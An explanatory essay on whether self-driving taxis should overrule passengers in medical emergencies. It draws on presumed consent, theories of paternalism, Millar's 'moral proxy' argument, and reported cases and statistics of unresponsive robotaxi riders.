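# Should a self-driving car overrule its passenger to save a life?

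## The question and the cases it covers

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself. Waymo, Zoox and Tesla run robotaxi services in American cities, and Baidu runs one in China. People fall ill, pass out and quarrel in robotaxis as they do in any cab, but there is no driver to notice and decide what to do. This raises an ethical, legal and engineering question about whether the car should act to protect a passenger's life when she cannot say what she wants, when she says no, or when the people on board want different things. Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century over the related question of whether anyone may interfere with an adult for her own good, and doctors face this question whenever a patient refuses treatment that would save her life.

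Suppose a woman is riding home in a robotaxi late in the evening when she gets a pain in her chest. There is a hospital nearby, and the car could take her there. The pain may come from a heart attack, in which case minutes count, or from indigestion. Nobody involved can tell which, and that includes the remote assistant, the company employee who can speak to passengers and advise the car from a distance. Now vary what she says:

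- She does not respond at all, though the assistant calls to her through the speakers.
- She says clearly, "Take me home."
- She says the same words, but her speech is slurred and confused.
- She says them while the companion beside her asks for the hospital.

The medical facts are the same in every case, and only the evidence of what she wants changes. When the woman is silent, the car's only instruction is the address she entered before the pain began, and it is hard to believe that she meant it to cover an emergency. Doctors in this situation rely on presumed consent, treating a person who cannot answer as agreeing to urgent help that most people would want. When she clearly refuses, she has given an answer, so there is no need to presume one. When her refusal is slurred, it is unclear whether she has made a choice at all. Her companion may know something useful, such as that she had a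 heart attack last year, but that does not by itself give him any authority over where she goes.

Austin recorded 99 calls about sleeping riders in Waymo's first nine months there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026). An emergency medical commander said about 3% of those riders needed a hospital, so silence is common and usually harmless. Nobody knows how often a sick rider refuses help, because robotaxi companies do not publish figures on emergencies during rides, as Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls* notes. The best-known medical case involved no conflict. Fortune (2025) reported that in December 2025 a woman gave birth in a Waymo that was already taking her to a San Francisco hospital. Company staff noticed "unusual activity", called her and alerted 911,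 and the car got there before the emergency services did. If she had been on her way home and had insisted on staying on course, the staff would have had to decide whether to overrule her.

### Who controls what

A person's options when a car overrules her depend on what she can still control. SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes a widely used scale of driving automation, and three of its levels matter here. In an assisted car (Level 2), the system can steer, brake and keep its distance, but a driver has to watch the road the whole time and can counter the system by steering or braking herself. A car with conditional automation (Level 3) does all the driving in certain conditions, such as a motorway traffic jam. The driver may look away, but she has to take over when the system hands control back. A robotaxi (Level 4) needs no driver within its service area and brings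 itself to a stop if something fails.

*Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy* (Santoni de Sio and Fossa, 2023) uses a different division from this scale, taken from the traffic psychologist John Michon. Operational control means working the pedals and the wheel, tactical control means choosing manoeuvres such as overtaking or stopping, and strategic control means choosing the destination and route. A driver in an assisted car has a share in all three, while a robotaxi passenger has strategic control and a little tactical control. According to Waymo's *Fully autonomous FAQs*, riders can change the destination, have the car pull over or cancel the trip. Waymo's *In-car features* prohibits them from using any controls except those for the screens, seats and windows, and PYMNTS's *A New Kind of Uber* reports that the ride stops if anyone touches the steering wheel or tries to sit in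 the driver's seat.

The difference between drivers and passengers affects how to read the evidence, because much of the research on machines that overrule people studied drivers or pilots while they were steering. If automatic braking activates while a driver is pressing the accelerator, her input conflicts with the machine's, and she may have seen something the sensors missed. Santoni de Sio and Fossa's example of a troubling system, a speed control that nobody can override even in an emergency, involves the same kind of conflict. A passenger has asked the car to take her somewhere but is not steering it.

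The destination is nearly the only decision that a self-driving car leaves its passenger, so a car that changes it takes away most of the control she had. Santoni de Sio and Fossa also point out that full automation could let people travel independently when impairments keep them from driving. These people would be less independent if the car might not go where they ask.

### Four kinds of override

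In this report, a car overrides an occupant when it acts against what she has said or done, or refuses to do what she asks. There are four kinds of override, which differ in how much they impose on her.

The mildest way for a car to overrule its passenger is to decline an order. Griffith's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* describes how Doug Fulop and two other passengers were riding through San Francisco when a man began punching the windows of their Waymo and shouting that he would kill them. They called the support line, but Waymo told them it would not direct the car away while someone was standing nearby. The attack went on for about six minutes. Waymo left the passengers in a frightening place without moving or restraining them, and the rule that kept the car still protects people outside it.

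Stopping the car imposes more on the passenger, since it interrupts or ends a journey they wanted to continue. According to a help page that Waymo had online in May 2024, its cars would pull over, or even stop in the road, if the system determined that to be the safest course. But stopping can also put passengers in danger. In Wuhan, more than 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped one evening, and the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) describes riders afraid to get out because they were in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides. Police reported no injuries. The cars stopped because of a malfunction, not to overrule anyone, but the riders would have been in the same position if the cars had stopped to protect them. For the woman with chest pain, stopping would also delay treatment, unless an ambulance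 could reach her sooner than the car could reach the hospital.

Changing the destination goes further still, because it takes her to a place she did not choose. She may have a child waiting at home or be afraid of the bill. But she can still leave if the doors open when she arrives.

Keeping her inside removes that way out. Waymo does not claim the power to keep passengers in. After one of its cars stopped on a highway, riders complained that it would neither move nor let them out. The company replied, in Futurism's *Pump the Brakes*, that passengers can always leave by pulling the handle twice, once to unlock the door and once to open it. Video from the car shows an on-screen request for the riders to exit, so it seems nobody meant to hold them. But a frightened passenger who does not know about the second pull is still shut in.

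The four need separate answers because a reason good enough for declining an order may not justify locking a door. Suppose the assistant is not sure that the woman understands what is happening to her. That doubt is a good reason to ignore her request to end the call, or to keep her waiting for half a minute while someone asks a few questions. If she turns out to be lucid, she has lost half a minute. But holding her in the car because of the same doubt would risk imprisoning a lucid woman. The reasons can also differ in kind. A human cab driver who refuses to speed, whatever the passenger offers, is only saying what he will not do and claims no authority over her. His reason for refusing would not justify locking her in, because the company would need the authority to decide about her to do that.

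A weakness of this ranking is that it depends on where the woman first asked to go. If she set out for the hospital and changes her mind on the way, a car that keeps going has only declined an order. If she set out for home and the car takes her to the hospital, it has changed her destination. The two cases look much the same to the passenger, and it would be odd if the company were less at fault because of the destination she first entered.

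### The terms of the argument

Autonomy here means a person's authority to decide about her own life. The European Commission's 2020 expert report on automated vehicles, which Santoni de Sio and Fossa take as their starting point, ties it to people's "capacity to decide about their movements". A passenger exercises autonomy when she picks the coast road for the view, even though it takes twenty minutes longer.

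Paternalism is interference with someone, against or without her will, for her own good. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin gives three conditions. X acts paternalistically towards Y if (1) X's act or omission interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy, (2) X does so without Y's consent, and (3) X does so only because X believes it will improve Y's welfare or otherwise promote her good. Taking the woman to hospital purely for her sake, after she has clearly refused, meets all three conditions. In a robotaxi, X is best read as the people who wrote the car's policy or the assistant who applies it, since it is doubtful that the car believes anything about her welfare.

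The conditions fit other cases less neatly. Dworkin separates acting without consent from acting against it, because a person who does not know what is going on neither consents nor refuses. The silent passenger therefore meets the second condition, and whether helping her is paternalism depends on whether it interferes with her liberty or autonomy. The word "only" in the third condition is a bigger problem, because a company that sends a passenger to hospital partly for fear of a lawsuit would not, strictly, be acting paternalistically. Dworkin asks whether that wording is too strong. For robotaxis it probably is, because the passenger has the same complaint whatever the company's motives. *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a wider definition, under which interfering with a person's decision-making is enough. A screen that hid the "home" button as soon as a passenger complained of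 pain would then count, even if the car never moved.

Soft paternalists accept such interference only when the person's choice is not voluntary or informed. Their standard example is John Stuart Mill's man about to cross a damaged bridge. If nobody can warn him in a language he understands, others may hold him back until they find out whether he knows its condition. If he knows and still wants to cross, they must let him. Similarly, if a passenger asks for a street without knowing it has flooded, the car may stop and tell her. Dworkin's wording permits interference to find out whether a choice is voluntary, whereas Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, leaves room for restricting a choice that was not substantially voluntary, so the two could treat the slurred "take me home" differently. Hard paternalists hold that interference can be right even when the choice is voluntary and informed. If a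 seat belt law aims only to protect an adult who knows the risk and would rather go without, justifying it requires a hard paternalist argument.

Doctors decide whether a choice is the kind soft paternalists respect by assessing decision-making capacity, which is the ability to understand, appreciate, reason about and express a particular choice at a particular time. Capacity can vary from one choice to another, so a passenger who has been drinking may be able to choose between her own flat and her sister's but unable to weigh up whether a chest pain needs a doctor. No one can judge capacity from the sound of a voice, since some people always slur their speech but understand everything.

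Under Mill's harm principle, power may be used over people against their will only to prevent harm to others. The principle allows a car to stop when a passenger lunges for the steering wheel in traffic, but forbids it to take her to hospital after she clearly refuses, as long as only she is in danger. In his earlier article *Paternalism*, Dworkin finds two arguments in Mill for this strict rule, one from consequences and one from the absolute value of free choice. He thinks the argument from consequences can support a presumption against interference but not an outright ban.

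### How this differs from the crash dilemma

Most public debate about the ethics of self-driving cars has been about a different problem, the crash dilemma, in which a collision is unavoidable and the car can only hit one group of people or another. In *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, Nyholm (2023) traces this dilemma to the philosophers' case of a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it towards one. In the Moral Machine experiment, millions of people looked at cartoon versions of the dilemma and judged whom the car should kill. In Jason Millar's tunnel problem, which appeared in The Conversation, the choice is between the life of the person in the car and that of a child in the road.

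There is no time to consult anybody in a crash, so someone has to decide beforehand what the car will do. The woman with chest pain may have ten minutes, which is enough for the assistant to ask her what she wants, tell her what the symptoms might mean and ask again. No one else has to die for her to reach the hospital, and the person who objects is the one whose life is at stake. The outcome of each choice is also given in the crash cartoons, whereas nobody in the robotaxi knows whether she is having a heart attack.

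Findings about crash dilemmas therefore apply poorly to this question. According to Nyholm, the team behind the Moral Machine found that people want their own car always to save its rider, but want other people's cars to minimise overall harm. That finding concerns conflicts between riders and strangers, not whether riders want to be saved from their own decisions. The thought experiment that looks closest, a self-driving ambulance that the philosopher Frances Kamm imagined in 1996, also sets riders against strangers, and no patient in it asks to go home. Its designers must program it either always to rush dying patients to hospital, even if that means crashing into pedestrians, or never to do so.

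As in the crash dilemma, a robotaxi company has to decide in advance what its software and its assistants may do when a passenger refuses, even if there is time to talk to her during the ride. That time can run out, because a woman who says "take me home" may be unconscious two streets later, with her refusal on record and nobody able to ask whether she still means it.

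## Passengers who cannot answer

When a passenger stops answering, the robotaxi company is in much the same position as a doctor whose patient arrives unconscious. Doctors normally need a patient's agreement before they treat her, but no emergency team waits for her to wake up before it stops her bleeding. The team relies on presumed consent. Legal systems word the rule differently, but it usually has five conditions:

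- The patient cannot decide for herself, and nobody can rouse her in time to ask.
- Delay would put her life or health at serious risk.
- The team cannot reach anyone with legal authority to decide for her in time.
- Most people in her condition would want the treatment.
- The team knows of no earlier refusal that covers it.

This permission is narrow. A surgeon may stop the bleeding after a car crash but may not repair an old hernia during the same operation, because the hernia can wait until the patient can discuss it. The permission also ends once she wakes up and can speak for herself.

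The condition about earlier refusals is the hardest to apply in a car. Many Jehovah's Witnesses carry a card refusing blood transfusions, and a doctor who finds one on an unconscious patient can no longer presume that she would agree to blood. The refusal is less clear when the woman with chest pain says "take me home" and then passes out. She turned down a trip to hospital for a pain that might have been indigestion but, as far as anyone can tell, she did not mean to refuse help if she collapsed. Doctors ask whether a patient meant her refusal to cover what has happened since. By that test, the company could treat her like any other unconscious passenger, unless she had said with a clear head, "Even if I pass out, no hospital", or had left an advance instruction to that effect.

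Nearly every view about overruling people allows presumed consent when a passenger really is unresponsive. Mill objected to replacing a person's judgement with other people's, but an unconscious passenger is not making a judgement. Soft paternalists respect voluntary choices, and she has made none about the emergency. People who would save her even against a clear refusal have no reason to hold back when she has not refused.

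People still disagree about what justifies treating her. She has not consented, and an agreement she would have made does not bind her as a real one does. One could therefore argue that "presumed consent" is a polite name for doing what is good for the patient. The two justifications can lead to different decisions when a patient's wishes are unusual. If the justification is her good, doctors should weigh the card in her wallet against her life, but if it is what she would choose, they should follow the card. Doctors who respect the card are acting on the second justification.

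In practice, the dispute is about whether the passenger is really unable to answer and what would help her. Presumed consent depends on what most people in her condition would want, but the remote assistant does not know her condition, and on a cabin camera cardiac arrest can look like sleep. Most people in cardiac arrest would want all possible help, while most people asleep in a taxi would want to be woken when they got home.

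### When a driver stops responding

Carmakers already sell systems for drivers who stop responding. If a driver stops steering, braking and accelerating, Volkswagen's Emergency Assist warns her with sounds and a message on the display. If she still does nothing, it jabs the brakes to jolt her awake. Then it switches on the hazard lights, keeps the car in its lane and slows it to a stop. Some systems also move the car to the side of the road or call the emergency services. A driver who was only distracted can cancel the process by taking the wheel or pressing a pedal.

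The case for stopping is much easier to make for an unconscious driver than for an unconscious robotaxi passenger. The driver endangers everyone nearby, so Mill's harm principle would justify the stop whatever she might have wanted. A robotaxi drives just as well when its passenger is unconscious, so stopping it early makes sense only if that gets help to her sooner.

False alarms also matter less for drivers. A driver who falls asleep at 70 miles an hour needs stopping as urgently as one who has a stroke, so the car does not have to tell the two apart. A passenger asleep in a robotaxi is usually fine, so the company has to distinguish her from one who has had a stroke. If the company gets it wrong, she has no pedal to press and cannot object until she wakes up.

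### What happens in a robotaxi

Someone has to notice the problem before help can come. A conscious passenger can raise the alarm herself. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0003* (2025), which contains the passenger safety plan it submitted to California's regulator, describes a button on the in-car screen that any rider can use, including a companion who did not book the trip. Waymo typically answers calls within 60 seconds, and its app can also dial 911 directly. Zoox has an emergency call button above the seats. These features are little use to a passenger who is alone and unconscious.

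Whether she gets help depends on the company noticing. Waymo's support staff can look through the cabin cameras if they detect unusual activity or a broken rule, according to the Los Angeles Times, but that is different from watching every passenger for the whole ride. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the company has about 70 remote assistance agents on duty for some 3,000 robotaxis, or about one for every 43 cars. The ratio is only a rough guide, since these agents mostly advise the cars and a separate Rider Support team talks to passengers. Still, a passenger who slumps quietly in her seat could well go unnoticed until the car arrives and she fails to get out.

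Once someone has noticed, the assistant speaks to the passenger through the car's speakers and checks on her with the cameras. If she does not respond, company rules often require the assistant to call 911. If the assistant cannot tell whether she is breathing, Austin's dispatchers treat the case as a possible heart attack. Waymo's Event Response Team in the United States handles the more complex work with emergency crews. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) lists the checks for all its remote assistance agents, which cover driving history, criminal records, drug use, colour vision and spatial recognition. These checks are sensible for people who advise cars, but they would not help an agent tell whether a passenger is asleep or in a coma.

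It is less clear what the car itself should do. If a rider appears to be committing a crime, Waymo's staff end the trip so that the car can pull over somewhere safe, and they call 911. For medical events, the company commits only to assisting quickly, for example by calling 911 to send help to the car's location. It does not mention driving anyone to hospital. That plan dates from March 2025. Waymo submitted a new version for approval with its *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), and later added information about rider safety during operational disruptions, according to a status letter from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC, 2026).

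When the emergency crew arrives, it has to get into a car with no driver. TxDOT's *Texas First Responder Guide for Interactions with Automated Vehicles (AVs)* (2025) sets out the steps. Officers identify the car and the company that runs it. If the car is standing still, they park behind it with lights and sirens on and try to block it in. They ask the company to switch off the automation and help open the doors. If they cannot reach the company in an emergency, they shout into the car for someone to disable it, and if the doors still will not open, they break a window. Each step is reasonable, but together they take time that a crew would not lose with an ordinary taxi. Tom Dwiggins, a fire chief in a Phoenix suburb that Waymo serves, told the Los Angeles Times that firefighters on a four-minute response will not stop to research whose car it is. He wants one standard procedure for all companies.

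A taxi driver could reach back and shake a passenger who doesn't answer. David Margines, a director of product management at Waymo, argues that the company's cars can be safer in an emergency because a taxi driver may not know how to respond. He may be right about drivers who panic, but even an untrained driver can feel whether a passenger is breathing and begin chest compressions while someone on the phone tells him how.

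The delay can be long. Ditto Kasendar, an interior designer, fell asleep on a six-minute Waymo ride in Los Angeles and woke to find firefighters opening the door, nearly an hour after the trip had ended. An assistant had tried repeatedly to wake him before calling 911. He was unharmed and said the experience made him more likely to use Waymo. But a passenger in cardiac arrest would have died long before the door opened, regardless of how much of the hour passed before the 911 call. Shortening such delays would probably save more lives than any rule about where the car should go.

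### The arithmetic of sleeping riders

The problem is older than Waymo's service in Austin. When Cruise, backed by General Motors, still ran robotaxis in San Francisco, its staff called 911 three times in a couple of months about riders who turned out to be asleep, Digital Trends reported. Austin's emergency crews now call such riders "sleepers". The city's 99 calls in nine months come to about one every three days, and Austin officials put San Francisco's total for 2025 at 250. Nobody has published how many rides these calls came from, so we can't calculate a rate for either city.

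The 3% figure for riders who needed a hospital comes from Roger Patterson, a commander in Austin's emergency medical service. Suppose the company had a rule of driving every unresponsive rider straight to hospital. Let *p* be the share who need to go, *B* the benefit of the trip to someone who needs it, and *C* its cost to someone who does not. The rule does more good than harm only if

*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which is the same as *B*/*C* > (1 − *p*)/*p*.

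If *p* is 0.03, the right-hand side is 0.97/0.03, or about 32. The car would make about 32 needless trips for each needed one, so a needed trip would have to do more than 32 times as much good as a needless one does harm.

If the needed trip saves a life, driving to the hospital easily passes that test. A needless trip might take up a few hours, embarrass the rider and perhaps leave them with a bill, and most people would accept 32 such trips to save a life. But *B* is only the trip's benefit over what would have happened otherwise, and usually an ambulance would have come. If driving improves the outcome for just one in ten of the people who need a hospital, there are about 330 useless trips for each useful one. If driving delays treatment, *B* is negative, and driving fails the test however few sleeping passengers are taken to the hospital needlessly.

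The 3% is uncertain. If it describes the 99 Austin calls, it amounts to three people. A 95% confidence interval, the range of underlying rates that fit that count reasonably well, runs from about 0.6% to 8.6%. There could then be from about 11 to 160 needless trips for each needed one.

The figure also leaves out anyone whose illness never led to a call. A rider having a stroke might mumble when the assistant speaks to her, and the assistant might register that as an answer. Another might get out at her stop and collapse on the pavement. Patterson's figures count the calls that crews had to answer. That suited his purpose, since the agenda in City of Austin's *April 29, 2026 Public Safety Committee Special Called Meeting* (2026) lists him as briefing councillors on how emergency crews and self-driving cars interact. The figures do not show how many passengers were sick, or how many of them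 the assistants noticed.

Hospital trips are also an imperfect measure of how many riders needed hospital care. Crews may take in a very drunk rider as a precaution, and a sick rider may wake up, insist she is fine and refuse to go. We also can't tell from the figure whether anyone taken to hospital would have died without the call. Austin has a busy nightlife, so its robotaxis may carry more drunk and sleepy people than a service used mainly by commuters or by patients going to appointments. An unresponsive rider on the way to a clinic at 10 a.m. is probably more likely to be ill than one leaving a bar at 2 a.m.

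Better information would greatly change the ratio of sleeping to sick riders among those who don't respond. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a loud cabin alarm woke nine in ten of the riders who were only asleep and none of the sick ones. Of the 99, about 10 sleepers and 3 patients would remain, and the ratio would fall from 32 to about 3. A reliable breathing sensor would help similarly. But the assistant might count a sick rider as awake if she stirs at the alarm, so it should ask her a question that takes some thought, such as where she is going, and listen to the answer.

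Presumed consent supports the same conclusion. It applies only when nobody can ask the patient in time, so the car should first try to wake the woman, who may only be asleep. Almost any passenger would accept a loud noise, or the car unlocking its doors for a paramedic, because these would barely inconvenience her if she is well and may save her if she is not. It is harder to presume that she would consent to a hospital trip, since about 97 in 100 of the riders in her position apparently did not need one.

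Ambulance calls are a burden too, mainly on the city. "These calls are very resource-heavy," Patterson told the council, because they occupy crews that someone else may need. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, argues that companies have less incentive to fix a problem when somebody else takes responsibility for it. Waymo already has roadside workers who attend collisions, and it could send one to knock on the window when a rider is clearly breathing normally. If there is any doubt about the rider's breathing, the call should go to 911 at once, even if that sends ambulances to many riders who are only asleep.

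### Ambulance or hospital

Whether a self-driving car should take an unconscious passenger to hospital depends on what is wrong with her. In a cardiac arrest the heart stops pumping blood, and brain damage begins within minutes. Chest compressions keep some blood moving until someone arrives with a defibrillator, which can restore the heart's rhythm with a shock. A passenger alone in a moving robotaxi gets neither, so a ten-minute drive to hospital means ten minutes without treatment. Unless the hospital is practically in sight, the car should stop where people can reach her and unlock its doors while the assistant calls 911. A companion can start compressions as soon as the car stops. If she is alone, the assistant could ask passers-by for help through external speakers, which Waymo's cars can already use to play messages.

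An ambulance is also the better choice for many other causes of unconsciousness. Crews can treat an opioid overdose or dangerously low blood sugar at the roadside. They cannot treat a stroke there, but they can recognise one, choose a hospital with the right specialists and tell its staff that the patient is coming. A heart attack, in which a blocked artery cuts off blood to part of the heart muscle, can turn into a cardiac arrest at any moment, and the patient is much safer with a paramedic than alone in a car if that happens.

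The case for driving is strongest when the passenger has been shot or stabbed in the chest or abdomen. They may be bleeding internally, which only a surgeon can stop. Waiting for an ambulance delays the operation, so police in Philadelphia often take gunshot victims to hospital in patrol cars. A robotaxi could do the same, provided it went to a hospital with a trauma team, which might not be the nearest one. If the wound is on an arm or a leg, someone may be able to control the bleeding by pressing on it, so it could be worth stopping to let a bystander try.

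A robotaxi might also have trouble leaving the scene of a shooting. The Austin Chronicle reported that after a mass shooting in central Austin on 1 March 2026, a Waymo stopped in the road and blocked an ambulance, and firefighters and police tried for several minutes, without success, to direct other Waymos with hand signals. City officials said the blocked ambulance did not affect patient care. But a robotaxi carrying a wounded passenger would face the same closed streets and hand signals, and it has no siren to clear the way.

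According to TxDOT, robotaxi companies typically program their cars to avoid hospital entrances so that they do not obstruct ambulances. A car could therefore leave an unconscious woman at a kerb some distance from the emergency department, with nobody expecting her. A company that wanted to drive patients to hospital would have to arrange a stopping place and call ahead so that staff could meet the car.

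A woman in labour, by contrast, can usually say where she wants to go. The San Francisco birth was at least the second in a Waymo, after one in Phoenix. The passenger had chosen the hospital herself, so the case is not evidence about presumed consent, but it does show that a company can call for help without stopping the car. That is probably best for a normal labour with the hospital close by. If the baby is coming and something is going wrong, stopping to meet an ambulance crew may be safer, and while the car is still moving a dispatcher can advise the mother whether to stop.

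The assistant usually will not know which of these conditions she is dealing with. A 911 dispatcher is better placed to decide, because dispatchers are trained to ask about symptoms and can find out how far away the nearest crew is. If a passenger is alone and there is no sign of a wound, the sensible default is to stop somewhere accessible and wait for the ambulance, and to drive to hospital only if the dispatcher advises it. Suppose the dispatcher does, and halfway there the woman opens her eyes, asks what is going on and says clearly that she wants to go home. She can now answer for herself, so presumed consent no longer applies, and the company needs another justification to keep driving to the hospital.

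## The view that a capable passenger's refusal is final

If the woman wakes up on the way to the hospital and says clearly that she wants to go home, some people think the company has to take her home. Its staff may tell her more than once that she is making a mistake, but they must not keep the car going to the hospital. People who hold this view think the decision is hers even if she is wrong about her chest pain.

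The best-known statement of this view is in Mill's *On Liberty* (1859): "Over himself, over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign." Mill thought other people could reason with an adult, plead with her and warn her, but not compel her. One of his reasons was that she knows her own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else does, whereas outsiders rely on general assumptions, which may be false or may not fit her case. A robotaxi company that redirected a passenger with chest pain to a hospital would be assuming that people with chest pain want to go to one. But she may have had the same pain last month, spent a night on a ward and come home with antacids, or she may have incurable cancer and have decided in the spring to stop going to hospitals. The assistant would not have that information.

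This reason alone does not make her refusal final. The woman knows her history and her values, but she doesn't know the condition of her coronary arteries, and a cardiologist on the phone might judge the risk better. If her authority depended on knowing more than other people, she would lose it whenever somebody knew more. A defender of the view also has to claim that her life is hers to risk, however good the advice she turns down.

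Doctors were slow to accept that a capable patient's refusal is final. Until the later twentieth century they commonly made deeply personal decisions for their patients and often lied to them on principle, as the philosopher Jason Millar recounts in *Technology as Moral Proxy* (2015). Today a capable adult may refuse any treatment, including one that would save her life, for any reason or none. In 2002 an English judge applied this rule to Ms B, who was paralysed from the neck down and wanted her ventilator switched off, which her doctors had been unwilling to do. The judge found that she was capable of deciding and that the hospital had treated her unlawfully by keeping her on the ventilator.

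### The defibrillator and the off switch

Millar extends this rule from doctors to the people who design machines. He thinks the common view that devices are morally neutral, and that only their designers and users can do right or wrong, overlooks what happens when a device's settings determine whether somebody lives. His main example is the implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD), a device in the patient's body that monitors the heartbeat and shocks the heart if the rhythm becomes dangerous.

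His fictional patient, Jane, gets an ICD after a heart attack. Three years later, she feels light-headed in a meeting and then gets a jolt in the chest like the kick of a horse, followed by several more. Her doctors tell her the device performed perfectly and saved her life. Suppose she is later dying of something else and does not want anyone to restart her heart. She can tell the hospital staff not to resuscitate her, and they will respect that. But the ICD will go on shocking her until somebody deactivates it, and if the engineers gave her no way to do that herself, she needs another person's help to carry out her decision.

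Millar calls a device in this position a "moral proxy", by analogy with the relative who speaks for a patient who cannot speak for herself. He does not need to claim that an ICD has thoughts or intentions. It is a proxy in the sense that it carries out somebody's answer to a moral question. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If a device's settings settle a moral question when someone uses it, the device acts as a proxy for whoever chose those settings.
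2. When the question is whether to risk a capable person's life, she is the one entitled to answer it.
3. In medicine, a proxy must act on the wishes of the person entitled to decide.
4. The same rule should apply to devices.
5. So a designer who fixes the answer and gives the user no say treats her as a paternalistic doctor treats a patient.

Millar calls this "paternalism by design". He counts it as paternalism even if the designer picks what the user would have picked, because the user still had no part in the decision. He also thinks engineers can do it by accident. Dworkin's definition would not cover the accidental cases. An engineer who never thought about an off switch was not acting for Jane's good, even though she still cannot turn the device off.

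The third step comes from how courts and hospitals treat human proxies. An ideal proxy only passes on what the patient would choose, but real proxies find this hard. In a Canadian case that Millar describes, the parents of a severely disabled seven-year-old refused routine surgery to unblock a shunt that drained fluid from his brain, because they thought it would prolong a life of suffering. The Supreme Court of British Columbia found that their decision was not in his best interests. The dispute was about whether they could separate his interests from their own. Millar suggests that a well-designed device might do better than a relative because it has no feelings to get in the way. That may be true of an ICD, but the company that writes a robotaxi's settings has interests of its own, including avoiding lawsuits.

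Jane has had a proper say only if she meets the conditions of informed consent. She must be able to understand what the decision involves, be under no undue pressure, have a reasonably full set of options, and be free to change her mind at any time. An ICD that she cannot switch off fails the last condition, even if she was delighted to have it put in.

One objection is that Jane might use the switch by accident, in a panic or while confused. Millar agrees that designers should guard against accidents, but he argues that guarding against a deliberate and competent decision is different, and that putting an expert between Jane and the switch may be as bad as putting one between her and a human proxy. In a robotaxi, an "Are you sure?" screen would guard against accidents, while an assistant with the power to say no would stand between the passenger and her decision, as the expert would.

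Real patients have asked for what Jane might want. Pullman and Hodgkinson, in *The Curious Case of the De-ICD*, describe a man who wanted his ICD taken out. Staff told him it had saved his life at least twice and that he would almost certainly have a potentially lethal cardiac event within two years without it. They judged him competent but consulted and argued with him for more than eight months without changing his mind. Hospice patients have simpler reasons, since an active ICD can cause physical and emotional suffering at the end of life, according to the Catholic Health Association's *Implantable Cardiac Devices at Life's End*, although some people regard switching one off as assisted suicide. *Who Controls the Medical Technology Placed in Our Bodies?* (2025) presents a hospice case in which ethics consultants supported deactivation, and *The ethics of implantable devices* (2007) argues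 that both doctor and patient have the right to end the therapy.

The hospice cases are easier than the case of the woman in the robotaxi, who may have decades to live. The case of the man who wanted his ICD removed is closer to hers because his doctors expected the device to keep him alive, but they had eight months to find out whether he meant it.

### The tunnel problem

Millar's driving example is the tunnel problem. Steve is riding in a self-driving car along a single-lane mountain road towards a narrow tunnel when a child runs out and falls in front of the entrance. The car cannot stop in time, so it must either hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill Steve. Millar sometimes calls the person in the car a driver, but Steve is not steering, so he is effectively a passenger.

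If Google's engineers program a car always to protect its occupant, they make a decision about the life of its passenger, Steve, on his behalf, though he might think he ought to die rather than kill a child. In Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014), Millar compares this with a cancer patient's decision about chemotherapy, and he separates what the car should do from who should decide. He proposes telling users what is at stake and letting them choose the settings. He does not want designers to ask about every conceivable crash, since doctors too seek consent only when the matter is serious enough. *You Should Have a Say in Your Robot Car's Code of Ethics* (Millar, 2014) also suggests treating a manufacturer's failure to get consent on such questions as a kind of product defect.

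On Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, the philosopher Roger Crisp replied that the tunnel problem may have a right answer that nobody knows. Millar would let users decide whether to save themselves or the child, but would not let them choose a car that swerves only to avoid males. Crisp thought this limit was easier to explain if some answers are wrong. He also suggested choosing the option least likely to be wrong. By that test, other things being equal, the car should sacrifice its user, because many people think it wrong to kill the child and few think it wrong for a driver to give up her own life. A commenter objected that people approve of the driver's sacrifice because she chose it, and would not feel the same about forcing it on her. This is a good objection, and it supports Millar's position, because it means that who decides can affect whether an outcome is acceptable.

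Crisp's point about right answers is more troubling in the case of the woman with chest pain, because the right answer there seems clear. Nearly any doctor would tell her to go to hospital. Millar argues partly from the claim that end-of-life questions have no objective answer, and if he needed that claim, his argument would fail in her case. But the right to refuse treatment does not depend on it. A capable patient may refuse antibiotics that would almost certainly cure her pneumonia, and her doctor must respect the refusal even when sure she is wrong. Millar's argument is stronger if he drops the claim and relies on the patient's authority alone.

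The most damaging comment on the blog compared letting Steve choose to letting one of two patients who need the same organ decide which of them gets it. Steve can consent to a risk to himself but not to the child's death. Millar replied that he had meant to point out limits to engineers' moral authority, not to let owners override safety settings for their own benefit. That leaves open who should decide when two lives are at stake. No child is in front of the robotaxi, so as long as the woman endangers nobody else, Millar's argument fits her case better than the one he invented to illustrate it.

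### Choosing before the emergency

Other critics of ethics settings also had collisions in mind. Lin (2014), in *Here's a terrible idea*, argued that a setting only moves responsibility from the manufacturer to the customer, and that an injury the customer foresaw when choosing the setting may count as premeditated. This is a serious worry if the injured person is a cyclist, but if the only person at risk is the one who chose the setting, the defenders of her autonomy want her to take that responsibility.

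*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* argues against letting individuals choose and against imposing one setting on everybody, and concludes that cars should have no ethics settings. This conclusion is hard to apply when a passenger falls ill. A car with no instructions about chest pain keeps driving to its original destination, which suits a passenger who has refused to go to hospital but could kill one who has passed out.

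A setting also probably does not record a real choice about a later emergency. A robotaxi app might ask new customers whether the car should take them to hospital if they fall seriously ill, even if they refuse at the time. A healthy woman of thirty ticks "yes" because she wants to get to the airport. Four years later, she has chest pain during a ride. She now has a child at home and does not remember ticking the box. Her companion, who did not book the ride, never saw the question. Millar is suspicious of defaults and would make users switch such modes on explicitly, but that would not help much here, because the woman ticked the box without any idea of the situation she was deciding about.

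Millar's condition that a person can change her mind at any time also supports this view. If consent has to be ongoing, an earlier setting cannot override what a capable passenger says now. The setting can still serve as an advance instruction for when she can't speak.

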